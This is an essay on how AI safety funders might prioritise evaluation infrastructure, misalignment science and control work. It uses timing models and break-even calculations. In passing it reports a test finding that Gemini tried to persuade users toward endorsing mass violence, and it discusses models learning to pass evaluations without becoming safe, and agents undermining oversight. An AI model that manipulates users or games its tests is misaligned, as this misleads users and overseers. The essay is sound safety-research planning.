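Smaller funders can look for gaps. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth just over $1 million, about two-thirds of it for evaluation. The smallest, $63,000, went to a group that has built a common format for test results. Without one, the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, with no record of the testing conditions to explain the difference.

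### Four ways to order the spending

#### Infrastructure first

Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* makes the fullest argument for putting measurement first. He thinks people with technical skills can do most by building tools that change what regulators know and the cost of good behaviour. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared cameras made the leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU requires satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Similarly, American regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars because laboratories could test them repeatably on rollers that simulated road resistance.

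AI regulators lack such tools. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to run evaluations using standardised protocols, but Steinhardt points out that developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems. Good evaluation is also expensive, and METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. If the cost fell far enough, Steinhardt expects that developers and their customers would routinely want testing, much as cheap solar panels made clean electricity the default.

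In *Import AI 446*, Jack Clark agrees with the general thesis. He and Steinhardt both have a stake in it, since Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, builds evaluation tools and Clark has set up measurement teams at Anthropic.

Some evidence comes from AI itself. Founders Pledge reports that a FAR.AI test found Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused to endorse such violence when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The test clearly changed what Google did, but it is less clear whether Gemini became less manipulative on topics that nobody tested.

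The comparison with methane is weakest for behaviour such as deception. Physicists know how methane absorbs infrared light, and an inspector can visit a site to confirm a leak, but no comparable check can confirm that a model is deceptive. Steinhardt accepts that it is less obvious what to measure in AI than in climate science. His argument works best for things people can already count or check, such as the computing power a company uses and the tasks its models can complete.

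*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) raises a different objection, that AI measurements aren't independent of what they measure because the people who test models face the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives as the people who build them. Anthropic could remove much of METR's most informative evidence from a published assessment, whereas an oil company can't stop a satellite from flying over its wells.

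Public money might make the tests more independent. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a US government office that would pay outside experts to build tests in areas that companies neglect, with a budget of $5 million for each evaluation. One existing benchmark, which simulates the work of a small company, took 3,000 hours of labour worth nearly $1 million, not counting computers or prizes. The proposed office would mostly serve national goals such as faster clinical trials, but the same arrangement could pay for safety tests.

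#### Science first

Schmidt Sciences makes a good case for science work in the research agenda behind its call for proposals, although it also funds measurement and oversight. The agenda compares AI development to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that the properties they want will emerge. Researchers who don't know why a model misbehaves can only find failures after release and patch the symptoms.

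If a developer trains a model until it stops giving false reports on a test, the model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned what the test checks. Both versions get the same score and behave differently only when the situation changes. The agenda gives "passing evals" as an example of a goal that a model might learn instead of being safe. More tests may reveal the difference by luck, but researchers would know where to look if they could explain what training does to a model.

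Companies have little reason to pay for such an explanation. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) expects them to fix faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, and to neglect expensive basic research with no immediate commercial return. This makes science work a good use of public and charitable money.

But scientists need testbeds to study. Even the Schmidt agenda calls for them, in the form of simplified settings where misaligned behaviour appears reliably, so that researchers can compare methods. Nobody can say how long the science will take, so a funder who pays only for science is betting that it will come quickly. Goldwasser and Micali transformed cryptography with one good definition, but neuroscientists still can't predict a worm's behaviour forty years after they mapped its neurons.

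#### Control first

Control work can be useful before anyone has explained why a model is misaligned or built a good test for misalignment. A funder who expects extremely capable AI within three years may doubt that such an explanation or test will arrive in time. Control might also protect people while that slower work continues.

This argument supports starting control work now, but not spending everything on it. Someone still has to measure whether a safeguard works, and one that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Schmidt Sciences lists as an open question how to tell whether oversight methods will work against failures they weren't tested on.

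Another question is who should pay. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies already spend as much on safety as their commercial interests justify. If an outside funder pays for work a company wanted anyway, the company may spend less of its own money. Some control work is probably like this, since companies have obvious reasons to stop the AI agents they run from damaging company systems. Charitable money would add more where a safeguard protects outsiders or an independent group checks a company's safeguards.

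#### All three in parallel

The Schmidt programme comes close to this position, with one part on the causes of misalignment, another on measurement and interventions, and a third on oversight and control. Coefficient also spreads its money, and has a separate team planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years.

Funding everything can be a way to avoid choosing, unless the funder decides in advance what each part must achieve before it grows. The 1988 genome committee set such a condition when it put off large-scale sequencing until the technology was cheaper. IFP proposes similar conditions for its evaluation office. The office would start with a 12-month, $50 million pilot and become permanent only if it had commissioned five evaluations, leading AI companies had adopted them, and researchers had begun to make progress on what the evaluations measured.

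Those conditions would not screen out a bad test such as KDD Cup 99, which was widely adopted and on which scores rose close to 100%. A safer rule would make expansion depend on evidence that the test is valid. For example, its results could match those of a different test of the same property, or predict problems people later find in ordinary use. Science work needs other conditions, such as whether an explanation correctly predicts how a new model will behave. For control work, an independent team could check how often a safeguard misses harmful acts.

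### What early work is worth

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of work depends on when it is done. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity's future, for instance by causing extinction. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help, and somebody may later do the same work more easily with better tools. He thought research on a specific danger might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

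Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. The sooner researchers learn that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the less they lose. Training, better organisation and recruitment bring benefits for longer if they start earlier. Some research also benefits from an early start because its many steps have to happen in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason.

Measurement infrastructure fits several of these descriptions. A good test can show that a field is working on the wrong problem, and it can make later research more productive. But Ord counts an improvement as lasting only if it needs little upkeep. The standard weights that inspectors use need very little, whereas METR has had to replace its tasks because models became too capable for them. The argument about steps that must happen in order applies most strongly to science work.

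Ord advised people to leave most specific research for later decades when experts in one survey put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. Much less time is left now, and researchers can study models with some of the properties he could only guess at. The same reasoning therefore favours more specific work today, including control.

#### Preparing for the early case

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to prepare for early dangers even if they are unlikely. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives late, but only those working today can do anything about one that arrives soon. His model compares an extra unit of work for a "soon" scenario (*S*) with the same unit for a "later" one (*L*):

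value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work people will do before they need a solution. The last ratio has the later scenario on top because extra work brings diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra year of research raises that chance ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

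He collected a few estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the first model, the median values give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so the soon scenario deserved priority although it was less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumes that early work attracts more work later. Its median values give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest ones and 153 with all the highest.

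Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years, but the same formula can compare the next three years with the following fifteen. Used this way, it tends to favour control work and quick tests over long research programmes. How strongly it favours them depends on whether early scenarios are still neglected, and Ord now doubts that they are. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he writes that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against AI arriving early and may even be betting on it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin a few months later, he accepted that work for early scenarios has special advantages but recommended a balanced portfolio.

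Ord gives a wide forecast for transformative AI, which he describes as AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific progress. He puts an 80% chance on it arriving between three and 100 years from now, with a median of 2038. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks.

### When a testbed pays for itself

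A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the choice depends on the time available and on how likely a test is to be valid.

Suppose a funder has *T* years before the results are needed and the same budget each year. Building a testbed uses up *k* years of that budget. If the testbed is valid, which has probability *q*, it multiplies the output of later research by *m*. If it is misleading, it multiplies that output by *d*, which is less than 1 because researchers waste time on the wrong thing. The average multiplier is

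*M* = *qm* + (1 − *q*)*d*

Without the testbed, the funder gets *T* years of output. With it, the funder gets *M* × (*T* − *k*). Building pays only if *M* is greater than 1 and

*T* > *kM* / (*M* − 1)

Suppose the testbed costs one year's budget, doubles later output if it is valid and halves it if it is misleading. With a 70% chance of validity, the expected multiplier on later output, *M*, is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55, and the funder breaks even after 1.55/0.55 = 2.8 years. With a 40% chance, *M* is only 1.1 and breaking even takes 11 years. If the chance is one in three or lower, the funder never breaks even.

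Now suppose the funder first spends half a year's budget on a pilot, bringing the total cost to 1.5 years' budget. If the pilot finds faults that the designers can fix, and so raises the chance of validity from 40% to 70%, the break-even point is 4.2 years.

A pilot might instead show how good the design is without improving it. Suppose half of such pilots raise the estimated chance of validity to 70%, while the other half lower it to 10% and lead the funder to cancel the testbed. The funder then breaks even after 5.1 years on average, so stopping bad projects gives most of the benefit of repairing them.

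| Plan | Chance the testbed is valid | Break-even (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once, good design | 70% | 2.8 |
| Build at once, doubtful design | 40% | 11 |
| Pilot that repairs the doubtful design | 40%, rising to 70% | 4.2 |
| Pilot that only sorts good from bad | 40%, becoming 70% or 10% | 5.1 |

If work began at the end of 2026, Ord's forecast would give about an 80% chance of having at least 4.2 years and slightly more than a 50% chance of having at least 11. Kokotajlo's forecast, which concerns a somewhat different milestone, would give slightly less than a 50% chance of having even 4.2 years. People who disagree about whether to build a testbed may therefore agree about its quality and disagree only about how much time is left.

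#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most serious omission is the harm that could occur while a testbed is being built. It counts a year of building only as a year of lost research, but companies go on releasing models during that year, and in 2026 some models broke into real systems. Better research later can't undo a catastrophe that control work might have prevented, so no value of *M* justifies stopping control work during construction.

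A misleading test can slow research, but it can also lead a developer to release a dangerous model, in which case *d* should be negative. With *d* at −1 and the other numbers unchanged, a testbed with a 70% chance of validity has an *M* of 1.1, and the break-even point rises from 2.8 years to 11 years.

The calculation also assumes that the funder stops everything else to build. At current budgets that is unrealistic, because IFP's whole pilot would cost about 5% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Suppose a testbed takes a year to build and uses 5% of one year's budget while other research continues. Its break-even point is then

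1 + 0.05 / (*M* − 1)

which is about 1.1 years for the good design and 1.5 years for the doubtful one. This is a strong argument for working in parallel. When infrastructure is cheap compared with the research it serves, its price hardly matters, and the main concern is whether it is valid.

People may be scarcer than money. Steinhardt writes that evaluation needs a rare combination of technical skill and an understanding of how governance works, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If the same few experts would otherwise run control or science projects, building a testbed takes more away from that work than its share of the budget suggests.

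Uncertainty about the deadline can also change the answer. Suppose there is an equal chance of having 18 months or ten years, and the funder would have to stop other work for a year to build the good design. The testbed raises average output from 5.75 to about 7.4 years' worth of work, but output falls by 48% in the short case and rises by 40% in the long one. If the chance of success depends on the logarithm of total work, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the loss outweighs the gain and the funder shouldn't build the testbed.

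Others have modelled the timing question more fully. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that the field should probably spend more now, but it gives little guidance on which of the three kinds of work to fund.

### Faster progress on whatever has a score

Safety funders have to consider whether the tests they pay for will help developers build more dangerous models. IFP writes that "whenever an evaluation becomes well-used, the capability it measures improves". It cites FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of its launch in 2024. IFP considers such improvement an advantage, but it would be a disadvantage if the test measured how well a model can attack computer networks.

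This concern applies to tests that safety funders have sought. In a 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for harder tests of whether AI agents could automate AI research, carry out cyberattacks or undermine human oversight. It wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of serious danger. A developer could use the tests of AI research to find out which training methods make a model better at it.

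The size of this effect is hard to estimate. FrontierMath scores might have risen just as fast if nobody had published the test, because companies already wanted better mathematical reasoning and models were improving on many other tasks. Companies also have plenty of reasons to make models better at AI research, and their own ways to measure progress. An outside test probably has a larger effect where companies have no good measure of their own.

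A funder can reduce the risk by keeping the tasks private and limiting who sees detailed results. But secrecy also makes it harder for critics to find faults in a test, as Mahoney and Chan did with the DARPA intrusion data because they had the recordings. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it may be best to give a few independent auditors full access and publish only what regulators and the public need to know. Tests of honesty or manipulation can be more open, since the aim is faster progress on those problems, although developers may then train models to pass them.

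#### When AI does the research

AI models increasingly do research, and they improve fastest when they can check whether an attempt worked. *Will we get automated alignment research* rates how easily AI could speed up ten research areas, on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall rating combines seven factors, two of which appear in the table. The last row gives the average for five areas of capabilities research, such as training efficiency.

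| Research area | Clear feedback | Companies' incentive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 1.88 | 4.04 |
| Oversight of very capable models | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| Interpretability (studying models' internals) | 3.88 | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Control | 4.38 | 4.62 | 5.78 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 3.62 | 5.38 | 5.93 |
| Capabilities research, average | 7.50 | 9.13 | 6.45 |

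The ratings are less precise than they look. They combine the judgements of several AI models with one person's, made after about a week's work, by averaging them, and the overall figures depend on how much weight each factor gets. The large gap in feedback is still plausible, because a program can measure whether a new training method is faster, but nobody has an equally quick way to tell whether a theory of alignment is right.

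The case for funding infrastructure is stronger if AI can do thousands of hours of research on any problem where results can be scored reliably, because a new safety test is then worth more than it was when only people could use it. *Will we get automated alignment research* therefore recommends more safety benchmarks and more models deliberately trained to misbehave. It also warns that tools for automating safety research may speed up capabilities research.

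The same speed makes a bad test more dangerous. Human researchers took years to publish hundreds of papers on the KDD Cup data, but AI agents could fit methods to an equally misleading test in days and produce many agreeing results before anyone checked the test. A funder who expects AI to do much of the work should spend more on checking that a test is valid before making its score public.

*You should delay engineering-heavy research* argues that AI is making software so much cheaper that researchers should put off large engineering projects unless their value depends on timing. For a testbed, that might mean building polished software later and starting now on what AI can't easily supply, such as experts' judgements of hard cases, agreements for access to company data, and records of how today's models behave. Nobody can collect those records after a company withdraws the models.

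### Keeping a way out of a bad testbed

When funders pay for a testbed, they can't be sure it is valid, so they should make it easy to repair or abandon. This is easiest before anyone depends on it. McHugh found no sign that the DARPA intrusion test had a pilot, and Mahoney and Chan later got good scores on the test with a detector that looked at a single byte. A pilot can try a similarly crude detector. If a program that sees only the length and layout of a transcript can distinguish deceptive models from honest ones, the test is probably measuring something other than deception. Someone outside the team that built the testbed should run this check, because the builders lose their funding if the pilot fails.

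A testbed that passes its pilot will still become less useful as its contents get into training data. The protein structure contest avoids this by using new proteins in every round. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call required benchmark designers to keep a representative part of each test private and to compare scores on the private and public parts. A model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it in training. AI safety funders will have to pay for new material every year, though this won't solve the problem of models that recognise a test by its general style.

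For the most important properties, a funder should pay for at least two testbeds, built by separate teams with different methods. Regnault discovered that mercury thermometers were unreliable by comparing ones made of different types of glass. A company that reports results from only one bias test, BBQ, gives readers no such comparison. A second testbed roughly doubles the cost, which would raise the break-even point in the calculation above from 2.8 to 5.6 years if the funder stopped all other work to build both. When testbeds take only a few per cent of the budget, the extra cost is easy to justify. The two teams should agree beforehand on what they will do if their results conflict, so that neither can dismiss the other's results.

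Audits need their own budget, because researchers get more credit for a new method than for finding errors in an old dataset. The 1988 genome plan reserved an eighth of its money for shared services, including quality control. An eighth of IFP's $5 million per evaluation would be $625,000, enough to pay a small team to look for wrong labels, duplicates and accidental clues to the answers. The budget should also cover telling users about the errors, because a published correction may go largely unused, as it did with the intrusion dataset CIC-IDS2017. Dataset hosts should replace the old version on the download page and give each version a number that authors have to report.

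Finally, each version of a testbed should have an end date. AI safety researchers could revise most shared experiments and keep a few fixed, as climate modellers do, and run the old and new versions side by side for one round. The end date should not apply to funding for the team that maintains the testbed. The listed grant for the protein contest ended between two rounds, when the organisers would have needed money to prepare the next one.

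An end date works only if people switch. A large funder can get everyone to switch at once by requiring the new version in its grants, much as NIH and the Wellcome Trust required grantees to release genome data. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 spending in the table of funders, so it could probably do something similar. It could also commit much of the field to a bad test this way, which is a good reason to set the end date before awarding the first grant.
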